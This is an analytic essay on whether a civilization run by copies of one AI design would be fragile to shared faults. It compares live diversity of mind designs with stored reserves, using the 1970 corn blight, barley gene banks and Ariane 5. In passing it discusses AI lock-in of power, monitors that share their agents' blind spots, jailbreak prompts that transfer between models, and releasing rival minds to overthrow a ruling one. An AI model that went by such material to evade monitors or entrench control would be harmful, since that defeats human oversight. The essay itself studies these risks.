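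Error correction would deal with corrupted data and faulty calculations. To keep the overall error rate constant, the redundancy per operation has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion operations need about twice as much per operation as a million. Copies of everything needed to rebuild, scattered across the Earth and later across space, would protect against local disasters. Nuclear power or stored energy would keep the institution running after an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, which threaten life worldwide mainly because their dust blocks the sun.

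Copies that learn on the job might gradually acquire different goals. Resets would guard against this, as would supervisors who had seen less of whatever might have caused the change. For difficult decisions, the civilization could start many fresh copies, give each a slightly different background and take a majority vote, which would cancel out random drift.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the case by describing how a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". It would secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such steps would take it past a million years. If each step carried a 1% risk of failure, it would have an 84% chance of completing them all. But the process works only if the yearly risk roughly halves each time the period doubles. The last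 step alone would take about 655,000 years, so to keep its total risk at 1%, the yearly risk could be only about 1.5 in a hundred million.

Both works are mainly about whether an institution could keep its goals and its power. An institution might keep both and still have every copy make the same fatal mistake.

### Shocks that nobody foresaw

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilization this century. At that rate, civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilization should do better, because it would not need sunlight, could not catch biological diseases and could probably deflect asteroids.

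The estimate covers dangers that people already know about. Craters and fossils provide evidence of asteroid impacts over hundreds of millions of years, but a civilization of software has no such record. Some dangers to it might hardly affect living things. A severe solar storm, for example, does little direct harm to most animals but can damage power grids and satellites.

MacAskill expects surprises to become rarer, because no new inventions can upset a society that has made every major discovery, and better forecasting should make floods, droughts and diseases manageable. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. Until a civilization has made all those discoveries, though, it will keep producing new inventions, any of which could upset it.

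A civilization could avoid that danger by ceasing to invent. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely and still remain stable. But if it stopped inventing before it could travel to other planets, it would die with the Earth. It would also have to face any new natural danger with its old technology.

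They are less sure that an institution could remain stable for billions of years. They point out that humans have studied a 13-billion-year-old universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, so unknown physical events could disrupt it. They consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise stable institution, because another civilization might be at least as powerful. Under the models they find most convincing, the first sighting of an alien civilization is probably billions of years away. Unforeseen shocks are therefore very likely over such periods, but nobody can say how many to expect in the next million years.

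### Shocks to what the copies share

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction depends on errors being at least partly independent. This is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it, however the data are encoded. They also note that error correction only ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It cannot prevent harm from running a flawed program correctly, and if every copy has the same flaw, error correction will preserve it.

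Shared beliefs can fail in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when agents learn a misconception from common training data, adding more identical agents only strengthens the false consensus, since the new agents share the misconception.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the recent repeat of the missile-launch experiment, gives an example of a shared habit of reasoning. One step of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for instance when the points lie almost in a line. The same mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three programming languages. In 146 pairs of programs written in different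 languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Shared values could be fatal even if every copy reasoned well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a very capable world government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be good at preventing rivals from arising while its culture and population drifted "comfortably toward extinction". This could happen without an outside shock, and a better-run government might only make the outcome harder to escape.

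Uniformity has one advantage against faults that copy themselves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that biological diseases evolve because copying errors produce variation for natural selection to act on. In software, error correction could almost eliminate such errors, and frequent resets would remove much of the remaining variation, so something like a computer virus would be very unlikely to arise by accident.

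This argument is about how a fault starts, but uniformity helps a fault spread, whether it arose by bad luck or somebody designed it. Suppose each affected copy would pass a fault on to three others if all were vulnerable. In a uniform population, new cases would triple at each step until few unaffected copies remained. If the population had four equally common designs that mixed evenly and only one was vulnerable, each affected copy would pass the fault to 0.75 others on average, and the fault would die out. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about deliberate attacks, because some hacks might cause worldwide problems only where power is sufficiently centralized.

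Different designs give this protection only if a fault in one does not also affect the others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, cites research showing that prompts which defeat one model's safeguards also work on other models. The survey suggests that AI agents have less natural diversity than humans, though it adds that human systems can also fail together.

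### Survivors of a different design

In the coding experiment, the researchers also took a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three drawn from the 48 programs that passed the initial screening. Average failures fell from 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures by individual programs, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst group failed 419 tests, and nearly all of those failures must have come from mistakes that at least two of its members shared.

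A majority vote is a stricter test than survival, because if each program ran its own city, only one city would have to survive. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in these tests, so a program chosen at random would have a 56% chance of being flawless, and a random group of three would have a 92% chance of including at least one flawless program. This supports the idea that a different design would often survive, at least on one small geometrical task.

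For whole societies, the evidence comes mostly from analogy. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and colleagues compare the plurality of human institutions to the diversity of species in an ecosystem. They fear that as people hand decisions to a few similar AI models, mistakes that once varied between decision-makers will become shared. They cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through APIs. They are writing about a human civilization that relies on AI, where people could still notice a failure and replace the system, whereas in a uniform AI civilization that job would fall to minds with the same design as the ones that failed.

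Survivors also have to rebuild, and what counts as rebuilding depends on what the civilization values. MacAskill argues that some civilization may return even after a total loss. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at about even.

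By that measure, losing a uniform AI civilization would not leave the region empty forever. But most civilizations would not count being replaced by aliens as survival. A uniform civilization might likewise consider it a defeat if another mind design outlived it and rebuilt the cities to serve different goals. How well other designs protect such a civilization depends on how much of its values they share.

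### Finding a new response in time

Identical minds can know many different responses, so a uniform civilization does not necessarily lack ideas. Its members can also search in parallel. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites research in which taking several attempts from one model raised the share of programming problems solved. It also cites a finding that attempts from different models solved more problems than attempts from a single model.

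An invented example shows why both can be true. Suppose 10% of problems are impossible for a design, and it has a 1% chance of solving any other problem on each attempt. With a thousand attempts per problem, it would solve almost 90% of all problems, and even a million attempts would not take it above 90%. Adding a second design that could solve half of the problems the first can't would raise the total to 95%.

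The best reply is that the copies could design other minds when they needed them. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems that test modified versions of themselves or entirely new systems to replace them. If a danger took decades to develop, a capable civilization might design many kinds of mind before it became serious. The reply is much weaker for fast shocks, especially because the institution's safeguards rely on thorough testing. A new design that takes a year to test would not help against a threat that becomes fatal within a month, unless the institution was willing to use it untested.

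Resets have a similar weakness. They remove whatever a copy has picked up since its last tested state, but that state may itself be vulnerable. If a message disables any fresh copy that reads it, it will also disable each replacement that does. The institution could make its copies avoid such inputs, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for arguments that keep changing the copies' values. At the extreme, it could refuse to investigate any unnecessary ideas or technologies, which would keep its values stable but restrict the search for responses to new problems.

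Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fleet of identical AI monitors has the same blind spots as the agents it watches, and recommend using different underlying models for the monitors instead of adding copies of one. In their mathematical model of financial losses, better detection and response reduce ordinary losses but not the risk of a sudden, irreversible collapse of the whole system. Only prevention, such as removing weaknesses and setting hard limits in advance, reduces that risk.

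Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during a period of isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. It could do so quickly because other countries had kept making and improving them. A civilization that had removed every alternative to itself would have to invent from scratch any response it lacked.

### Decay and single points of failure

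A uniform civilization could also weaken without any outside shock. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson notes that some kinds of system improve with age while others decay. Large software systems become harder to change as additions make their parts more interdependent, until somebody rewrites them from scratch. Legal codes also grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many competing firms tend to keep innovating, but innovation drops sharply when a few firms dominate. Hanson fears that global governance would behave more like an ageing firm or program than like a competitive industry, and would also become a single point of failure for the world.

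Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson notes that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age, although a paper cited in a 2023 addition to the post found that premodern states did become more vulnerable as they aged. The copies would not age, because the institution could restore them to their original state. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that an AI institution could avoid the main causes of past political collapse, such as foreign invasion, succession disputes and soldiers who change sides.

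But large programs decay because the connections between their parts multiply, and resetting each mind would not simplify the laws, factories and power systems the minds had built. Replacing old software usually requires either a working alternative or programmers who can keep operating while they write one. A uniform civilization could plan periodic rewrites, though it would have to run two systems during each changeover. Hanson asks whether keeping a system simple and modular, with few dependencies between its parts, would be enough to prevent decay, and leaves the question open.

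In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson considers what might happen if governments became much more effective. Those with harmful goals would decline faster and those with good goals would flourish, so differences between places would help humanity in the long run, though the transition might be painful. This depends on several places having different goals, and a single world government would try only one.

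Hanson also thinks that human culture has already lost much of its variety, as hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to one elite culture. Readers of Overcoming Bias have objected that contact between cultures may mainly have eliminated worse ones, and that the trend may be reversing as the internet fragments and American influence declines. Hanson replies that such trends fluctuate, but integration has increased over the centuries. The dispute matters for AI because a decline in variety looks the same whether it removes mistakes or options that may be useful later.

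### Kinds of diversity and what they cost

Spreading copies across several continents takes fewer resources than maintaining several kinds of mind, but it protects against fewer dangers. The table compares five ways the minds of a civilization might differ.

| What differs | Main protection | What can still destroy everything | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fires, earthquakes and other local damage | Any flaw in the shared design | Extra sites and slower communication |
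| Role | Bad information or attacks that reach only some jobs | Flaws that affect the design in every job | Copies are harder to move between jobs |
| Method | Faulty procedures and shortcuts | Flaws in the mind that uses the methods | Duplicated work and disagreements to settle |
| Mind design | Flaws in one design's structure or training | Shared infrastructure, training data or goals | Separate development, weaker designs and renewed selection |
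| Values | Goals that lead to disaster when pursued | Shocks too severe for any of the minds | Conflict and difficulty cooperating |

The argument for stability already includes some of the easier kinds of variety. Finnveden and colleagues would scatter copies geographically, give voters different backgrounds, and present the same evidence to different copies in different orders. These measures can reveal a judgement that depends on chance, but not one that copies with the same design would make whatever their backgrounds.

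A civilization with several mind designs has to develop and test each one, and some will be worse than the best. The work involved depends on what varies. Hodel and West write that AI systems can differ in size, architecture, later training and the instructions they receive. A civilization could vary the instructions with almost no effort, while a new architecture would require much more work.

Counting designs can exaggerate how diverse a civilization is. Hodel and West instead use the effective number of models, a measure from ecology equal to *e* raised to the entropy of the models' shares (calculated with natural logarithms). If one design makes up 98% of a civilization and two others 1% each, the effective number is only 1.1. The two small groups could still save the civilization if they had enough resources to rebuild, but they would hardly affect its everyday decisions.

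Differences between designs also let selection among them begin again. Suppose two designs start in equal numbers and one multiplies 1% faster each year. After a thousand years, the faster one will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to 1. It might have grown faster because it was better at acquiring resources, even if it was worse at surviving rare shocks. A guaranteed minimum share for each design would prevent this, but some authority would have to enforce it, and the designs would then all depend on that authority.

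Chin and colleagues propose a gentler way to limit concentration, in which AI companies' obligations increase with their importance. Their model is the international rules that require the largest banks to hold more capital the more important they are to the financial system. Regulators keep the highest category empty to discourage banks from growing into it. A civilization could apply the same idea to mind designs by requiring larger safeguards for any design that ran a large share of its essential services.

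### Different methods with shared values

Conflict would be less likely if minds of different designs had the same values. Chin and colleagues treat sufficient variety and compatible goals as separate requirements for control, despite the trade-off between them.

Finnveden and colleagues describe an arrangement that could meet both requirements. A central group of minds would interpret the institution's goals, and the others would only have to want to do what the group intended. A worker with an unusual design would not need to understand every goal, because it would ask the group when unsure. Supervisors could test whether it predicted the group's answers reasonably well and wanted to follow them.

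They accept that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on an interpretation. They still prefer it to letting each part of the institution maintain its own version of the values, because small differences might then grow into a conflict worse than the problem the arrangement was meant to solve.

A shared statement of goals can also cause shared mistakes. In the launch experiment, some of the AI-written programs failed because the specification was unclear about how to measure certain angles. Methods may also be hard to separate from values. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many habits of thought. If AI values are like that, a mind that thinks differently will probably interpret the same goals differently.

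One compromise is for the designs to share only a few values, such as never attacking one another and helping to rebuild any design that is lost, while differing on much else. MacAskill describes treaties in which two countries build military and police AI systems that are loyal to the treaty, and each country verifies the other's systems. This could greatly reduce the risk of war, but a flaw in the treaty or the verification method would affect both countries.

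A balance of power might even last without a treaty. MacAskill thinks defending a star system may be much easier than conquering one, in which case groups with different values could each keep their territory indefinitely. Distance would also slow the spread of a dangerous message or program. But it would slow rescue too, and groups with little in common might not want to restore one another.

### A hundred shocks

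The common-cause model can show how much these differences might matter over time. With a tenth of each design's risk shared, the chance of total loss in each shock was 5% for one design and 0.51% for three. Suppose that after each shock the survivors restore every design that was lost. The chances of surviving 100 shocks are then

one design: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

three designs: 0.9949¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

All the inputs are invented, so neither figure is a forecast. The next table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter most.

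| Assumption | One design survives | Three designs survive |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.6% | 60% |
| Survivors never restore a lost design | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Half of each design's risk strikes all designs | 0.6% | 8% |
| Only 1% of each design's risk strikes all designs | 0.6% | 94% |
| Conflict between designs adds a 1% risk of total loss per shock | 0.6% | 22% |
| Each design's risk is 0.5% per shock | 61% | 95% |
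| There are 10 shocks instead of 100 | 60% | 95% |
| Each shock survived makes the next one a tenth less dangerous | 60% | 95% |

Restoring lost designs makes the largest difference. Without it, each of the three designs risks permanent loss at every shock, and after a hundred shocks the chance that at least one remains is only about three times the chance for a single design. A civilization that kept three kinds of mind but could not rebuild a lost one from the others' knowledge would lose nearly all the benefit of having three.

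The uniform civilization would also be safer if rivalry between the designs added more than about 4.5 percentage points to the risk of total loss per shock. The case for uniformity would be stronger, too, if it reduced each design's risk, for example by freeing resources for testing.

The last row of the table supports part of the stability case. If a single design learned enough from each shock to reduce its later risk by a tenth, it would survive a hundred shocks about as often as three designs that learned nothing. But it would still have about a 28% chance of failing during the first ten shocks.

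## Planned reserves as a substitute for living diversity

A uniform civilization could keep a single mind design running and store others. Stored designs do not compete with the running one and need few resources until somebody uses them. A reliable reserve might give the civilization most of the safety of running several designs, without the rivalry or duplicated work.

### Kinds of reserve

Stocks of energy, chips or raw materials cover a shortage whatever its cause, so they help against many unforeseen shocks, but they run out. Spare copies replace units that a fire or an attack has destroyed, but they do not help against a design fault. Stored alternative designs can replace a faulty one if they do not share its fault. Design capacity, which consists of knowledge, laboratories and working minds, can develop a design that nobody has stored.

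| Reserve | Example from farming | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Grain from earlier harvests | Covering a shortage | Runs out |
| Spare copies | More seed of the same variety | Replacing local losses | Has every flaw of the original |
| Stored alternative designs | Old varieties in cold storage | Replacing a faulty design | Can decay or go out of date |
| Design capacity | Plant breeders and their laboratories | Finding a response nobody stored | Takes time and needs surviving designers |

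These reserves can support each other. A year's stock of grain gives plant breeders a year to find a resistant crop, and old varieties give them something to start from.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that advanced AI would allow entire minds to be preserved, possibly including emulated human ones. A stored mind could judge a new situation once somebody started it, which no written plan can do. But the essay proposes storing minds to preserve an institution's original values, so in the terms of the table they would mostly be spare copies. Storing minds that think differently would require the same technology, but the institution would have to want such minds to exist.

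### Four conditions

Suppose a shock defeats the running design. A reserve can still save the civilization if four conditions hold:

1. The reserve contains something that works against the shock.
2. Somebody recognizes what has gone wrong.
3. There is enough time to put the reserve to use.
4. Whoever must release it still functions.

Living diversity requires less than planned reserves do, because only one running design has to withstand the shock. Systems of that design can work out the cause while they rebuild.

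In the earlier example of a hundred shocks, a single design had a 5% chance of failing in each shock and a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. If the civilization also has a reserve and refills it after each use, total loss requires both the design and the reserve to fail in the same shock. If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reserve works in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the cases where the design fails. The risk of total loss per shock then drops from 5% to 0.05 × 0.344, or 1.7%, and the chance of surviving all hundred shocks rises to about 18%.

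| How often each condition holds | How often the reserve works | Chance of surviving 100 shocks |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | – | 0.6% |
| 80% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 66% | 18% |
| 95% | 81% | 39% |
| 97% | 89% | 56% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

In the same example, three live designs had a 60% chance of survival. To match them, the reserve has to work about 90% of the time, which requires each condition to hold slightly more than 97% of the time. A single weak condition greatly reduces the chance of survival. If three conditions hold 99% of the time and the fourth only half the time, the chance falls to 7%.

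The 60% figure assumes that the survivors of each shock always restore the lost designs, but live designs can tolerate many failed attempts. If the survivors had only a 66% chance of restoring the missing designs before the next shock, three live designs would still have about a 58% chance of lasting through all hundred shocks, because survivors who fail can try again later. A reserve has to work the first time, because it is used only once the running design has failed.

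Shared causes also limit what a store of designs can do. In the example, a tenth of each design's risk came from a cause that strikes every design at once. If stored designs are just as vulnerable to that cause, a store of one alternative contains an answer in 86% of the cases where the running design fails. A store of two contains one in about 90% of them, and adding more would never raise the figure above 90%. The civilization could then match three live designs only if the other three conditions almost never failed. Storage may itself offer some protection, because until a design is released it is switched off and cannot read a message that disables every running mind.

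The calculation also assumes that the four conditions fail independently. If they always failed together, the reserve would work 90% of the time and the chance of survival would be 61%. If no two ever failed in the same shock, the reserve would work 60% of the time and the chance of survival would be 13%. Overlap improves the odds because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer shocks.

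Dependence between a condition and the shock itself is much more harmful. Each 90% has to be the probability that a condition holds after the running design has failed, which drills on ordinary days do not measure. Suppose the copies in charge of the reserve pass 90% of their drills but are also disabled by half of the shocks that defeat the other copies. The reserve then works 0.5 × 0.9³, or 36%, of the times the civilization needs it, and the chance of survival is only 4%. A uniform civilization is especially exposed to this problem if copies of the running design look after its reserves.

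### Barley in gene banks

A gene bank is a cold store of seeds or other living material that breeders can draw on. Gene banks hold about 466,500 samples of barley, according to *Advancing the Conservation and Utilization of Barley Genetic Resources*. Barley seed lasts much longer if curators dry it to 3–7% moisture and keep it at around −18 °C. But stored seed does not evolve, while the diseases that attack the crop do, so a sample that resisted the local diseases when collectors gathered it might have no resistance to them a few decades later.

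Jensen (2013), in *Ongoing domestication*, tested this with Beldi, a traditional Moroccan barley, and powdery mildew, a fungus. The journal version, *The Red Queen and the seed bank* (2012), is named after the idea that a population must keep evolving just to keep its place. A gene bank in Aleppo, Syria, had stored Beldi seed collected at five sites in northern Morocco in 1985. In 2008 the researchers gathered Beldi again from fields within 3 km of each site. They left out about a quarter of the new samples because genetic markers suggested that farmers had brought in other seed since 1985. To remove the effects of long storage, they grew both sets for a generation in the same greenhouse. Then they exposed cut leaves to eight mildew samples they had recently collected in the same area.

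In 40 comparisons, one for each pairing of five sites with eight mildew samples, the stored barley was more resistant in four, the farmed barley was more resistant in one, and 35 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two clear differences. In a field trial that measured how far mildew spread on plants it had already infected, the farmed barley did better in two of six pairs and the stored barley in one. The most resistant collection was a farmed one.

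Twenty-three years in storage had therefore done the barley little harm, although the mildew had changed considerably in the meantime. The farmed barley had apparently not kept pace with the mildew either. Most of the stored and farmed samples were moderately or highly susceptible to the disease.

Storage may have saved some rare genes. The researchers found 16 resistance genes in the 1985 seed and 21 in the 2008 seed, but only eight in both. Greene, Kisha and colleagues (2014), in *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature*, cite the study as evidence that stored seed keeps resistance genes that farms have lost. Jensen is more cautious, because the samples may have missed some rare genes. The genetic tests used 42 plants from each year, and a random sample of 42 would miss a gene carried by 2% of plants about 43% of the time. About 10% of the farmed barley plants had a gene called *g*,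 which did not appear in the 1985 sample and works against 82% of the mildew types in the region.

A gene bank can also lose or distort what it holds. Greene, Kisha and colleagues describe stored beans that had become less diverse than beans on farms, which researchers attributed to the way curators regrew the seed. Hopi maize that a gene bank had multiplied in Iowa differed from the maize that farmers still grew in Arizona. But a Mexican maize called Jala had hardly changed, because it was sampled well and regrown carefully. *Enhanced Seed Viability Correlates with Husk Adhesion in Barley (Hordeum vulgare L.)* notes that barley seed deteriorates faster at 4 °C than at −20 °C. A stored mind design could remain intact and still become useless if nobody made the hardware it ran on.

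A store can hold less variety than its number of samples suggests. *Mining the Australian Grains Gene Bank for Rust Resistance in Barley* reports that, of 318 samples checked for duplicates, 287 were genetically distinct. *Geography of Genetic Structure in Barley Wild Relative Hordeum vulgare subsp. spontaneum* notes that gene banks hold many samples of wild barley, but from a limited number of wild populations.

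Stored seed can be valuable even if no farmer plants it. Two mosaic viruses can cut winter barley yields by up to half, and new strains have begun to overcome the resistance of modern varieties. *Winter barley* describes how researchers at the Leibniz Institute of Plant Genetics and Crop Plant Research in Germany searched its gene bank for old farm varieties and wild relatives resistant to the viruses. The resistant plants had broken versions of a gene called PDIL5-1, which the viruses need in order to multiply. The team then edited two susceptible varieties to switch off the gene. In a greenhouse trial, the edited plants resisted infection and had normal growth and yield.

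The idea came from the gene bank, and design capacity turned it into a usable crop. The other conditions were easy to meet. Breeders already knew the viruses, the new strains had not yet caused large losses, and barley diseases cannot incapacitate plant breeders. The solution may not last, however. Panstruga (2024) reports an experiment in which powdery mildew evolved to partly overcome a different barley resistance, which also comes from a disabled gene and normally works against many kinds of mildew. A reserve of solutions therefore needs additions from time to time.

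### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from fertilizing themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s, companies avoided much of that work by using plants with "Texas cytoplasm", which makes them male-sterile. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the mother. Bauer reports in *The Corn Blight Problem* that between 85% and 90% of the American crop had Texas cytoplasm in 1970.

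The uniformity was easy to overlook because the hybrids differed in their other genes. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes a critic who argued in 1979 that the many brand names had disguised the uniformity. A new form of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight attacked plants with Texas cytoplasm. The fungus spread through the southeastern states between late February and June 1970 and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

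Bauer puts the loss at about 700 million bushels out of a forecast 4.8 billion, or roughly 15%, though this includes some drought damage. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%, while Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, writes that the disease ravaged an estimated 25% of the crop. Most of the corn had the same weakness across all regions, and some fields lost nearly everything, but most of the harvest survived because the fungus needed warm, damp weather, which some regions didn't have. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows yields far below normal in the southeast and normal or good yields in the northern and western Corn Belt.

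Several people had recognized the danger beforehand. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers in the Philippines discovered the mutation in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes a trial of two corn lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, in which only the line with the Texas type succumbed to a different blight. Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed symptoms of the southern blight in the fall of 1969, but companies had already harvested the seed for 1970. The next spring he warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", but it was too late to replace that year's seed.

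Companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the 1971 crop. They grew more over the winter and released new hybrids without the usual lengthy testing. Some farmers had to plant lower-grade seed from their own bins. By planting time in 1972 the problem was over. Workers went back to pulling tassels by hand. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* says that the replacement hybrids performed less well than the old ones but kept the country from losing its entire hybrid harvest.

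That last judgement is probably too generous to the reserve. The 1971 harvest set a record for yield per acre, but Bauer considers the weather the most important reason the disease was milder. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. Farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected, especially where the blight had been bad the year before. In late August, less than 20% of the corn area in the Corn Belt had moderate or severe infection. Still, the fungus had survived the winter there and appeared earlier than in 1970, so the half of the crop that was still vulnerable could have suffered much more damage in a warm, wet summer. Readers of Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) have also debated how much of the recovery was due to seed and how much to weather.

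The replacement seed was only partly a reserve in the strict sense, because resistant corn was still growing on farms and in breeding plots. A tenth or more of the 1970 crop did not have Texas cytoplasm. One seed company had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to the Texas type. A scientist there gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana, and the field looked so healthy that farmers drove long distances to see it.

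Resistant corn already growing in fields saves years compared with a packet of seed in cold storage. Suppose an acre of seed corn yields enough seed for 100 acres. The forecasts for 1970 imply a crop of about 58 million acres. If resistant corn already grew on 1% of that land, farmers could plant the whole area with its seed after one season. If the only source were a packet big enough for a hundredth of an acre, breeders would need five seasons. Software copies much faster than corn, so a stored mind design would avoid this delay, but it might still need months of testing and retraining before it could run a power grid.

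### The Ariane 5 backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. It had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, each with its own computer. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the rocket could switch over immediately. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) explains that both units ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The backup failed first, one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit.

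The fault was in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it could save time after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so one value became too large for the space the software allowed. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values could never get that large.

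When a unit detected the error, it shut down, as programmed. The board traced this rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense when a part breaks, but here it switched off two units whose hardware was working. The board noted that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates instead. A uniform civilization that automatically resets any copy reporting an error could make the same mistake and remove copies that would have coped well enough.

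Switching quickly to the backup did not help Ariane 5, because the backup did not work either. A ground test with simulated data from the planned flight would have revealed the fault, but nobody ran one. The inquiry board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* promised a review of how the rocket's systems handle double failures.

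The two cases differ most in how independent the reserve was of the failure. The corn blight left scientists, companies and farmers able to respond, and tracing the disease to Texas cytoplasm also showed them which seed to plant. On Ariane 5, the fault that disabled the main system had already disabled the backup. A uniform civilization with a fault in its mind design would be closer to the rocket's situation, unless somebody or something of a different design looked after the reserve.

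### Cost and conflict

Reserves have two large advantages over live diversity, and either could outweigh a reserve's lower reliability. The first is that stored designs cannot fight one another. In the hundred-shock example, if conflict between three live designs added a 1% risk of total loss per shock, their chance of survival fell from 60% to 22%. A reserve would match that 22% if it worked 70% of the time, which requires each condition it depends on to hold about 91% of the time.

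A reserve also takes fewer resources than several live designs, which leaves more for testing the one in use. If the extra testing reduced that design's risk from 5% to 1.5% per shock, a reserve that worked only 66% of the time would match three live designs. As long as somebody maintains them, stored designs also avoid the selection that can eliminate a slower-growing live design.

Maintenance is hard to justify, however, when nothing goes wrong. Suppose serious shocks come once a century and the design in use fails in one out of twenty of them. The civilization would then need its reserve about once in 2,000 years, and the reserve would look like waste at every budget review before then. Seed companies had good reasons to adopt Texas cytoplasm, which saved labour every year and had no known drawback when they introduced it. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn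 Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was more bad luck than gross error. If so, even competent planners should expect similar failures.

A reserve can also cause conflict. Whoever decides when to release a different kind of mind could release it to overthrow the one already running. *AGI and Lock-in* expects a dominant institution to prevent others from building one of similar strength. Such an institution might see an independent store of rival minds as a threat, and keep it too small or too tightly controlled to be useful in an emergency.

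### Small live populations, trials and independent release

A civilization can combine a reserve with a little live diversity. In the hundred-shock example, adding a second live design raises the chance of survival from 0.6% to 49%. Adding a reserve that works 66% of the time raises it further, to 78% if the reserve works equally well against everything that can destroy both designs, or to 56% if it doesn't help against the cause that strikes all designs. Adding a third live design instead of the reserve would give 60%, so the reserve is either better or nearly as good.

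The second design could be a small population of variants that does real work in a few places and is large enough to rebuild from. It would keep up with current conditions and could expand without waiting for anyone to open a store. A separate store would protect against anything that reached all the running minds.

Plant breeders have combined stored reserves with living diversity for decades. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Rare today, relevant tomorrow* describes an experiment in California that began with crosses between 28 barley varieties from around the world. Researchers mixed the resulting seed, sowed a sample, and then sowed part of each harvest the following year for 58 generations, using 5,000 to 20,000 seeds a year. They also kept samples of the harvest along the way. The living population could adapt to its surroundings, and the stored samples could preserve types that it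 later lost.

Regular trials make it more likely that a reserve contains a working design. Suppose a stored design has a 2% chance each year of becoming unusable without anyone noticing, and that every trial finds and repairs the problem. With a trial every 50 years, the design would be usable only 63% of the time. A trial every five years would raise this to 95%. For the reserve to match three live designs, the stored design for each condition must be usable 97% of the time, which would take a trial every two or three years.

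A useful trial exposes the reserve to realistic threats, which the engineers of Ariane 5 did not do with their backup. *Selection of Spring Barley Varieties for Exploiting Quantitative Resistance* reports tests of 2,804 barley samples from the Czech gene bank against nine mildew samples from six continents. Laboratories had kept the mildew alive, in one case since 1953. The researchers had to leave out some of the barley because too few seeds germinated, a problem better found before an emergency. Trials against old threats give only indirect evidence about how a reserve would fare against a new one.

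How often a store needs fresh material depends on how fast conditions change outside it. Greene, Kisha and colleagues compared stored and wild samples of a rare American clover and concluded that collectors could wait more than fifteen years before collecting again. But they also cite rice varieties whose traits changed significantly on farms within seventeen years, as farming methods changed. A civilization could likewise set the interval by comparing its stored designs with current ones, and shorten it if the two were diverging quickly.

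A keeper with the authority to release a reserve can fail to act or can act wrongly. Suppose each of three keepers has a 90% chance of functioning when the civilization needs the reserve, and a 1% chance in an ordinary year of calling for its release by mistake. If they fail independently, the chances of a missed release and of a mistaken one depend on how many keepers have to agree.

| Keepers who must agree | Release possible when needed | False release in a year |
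|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.03% |
| All three | 73% | 1 in a million |

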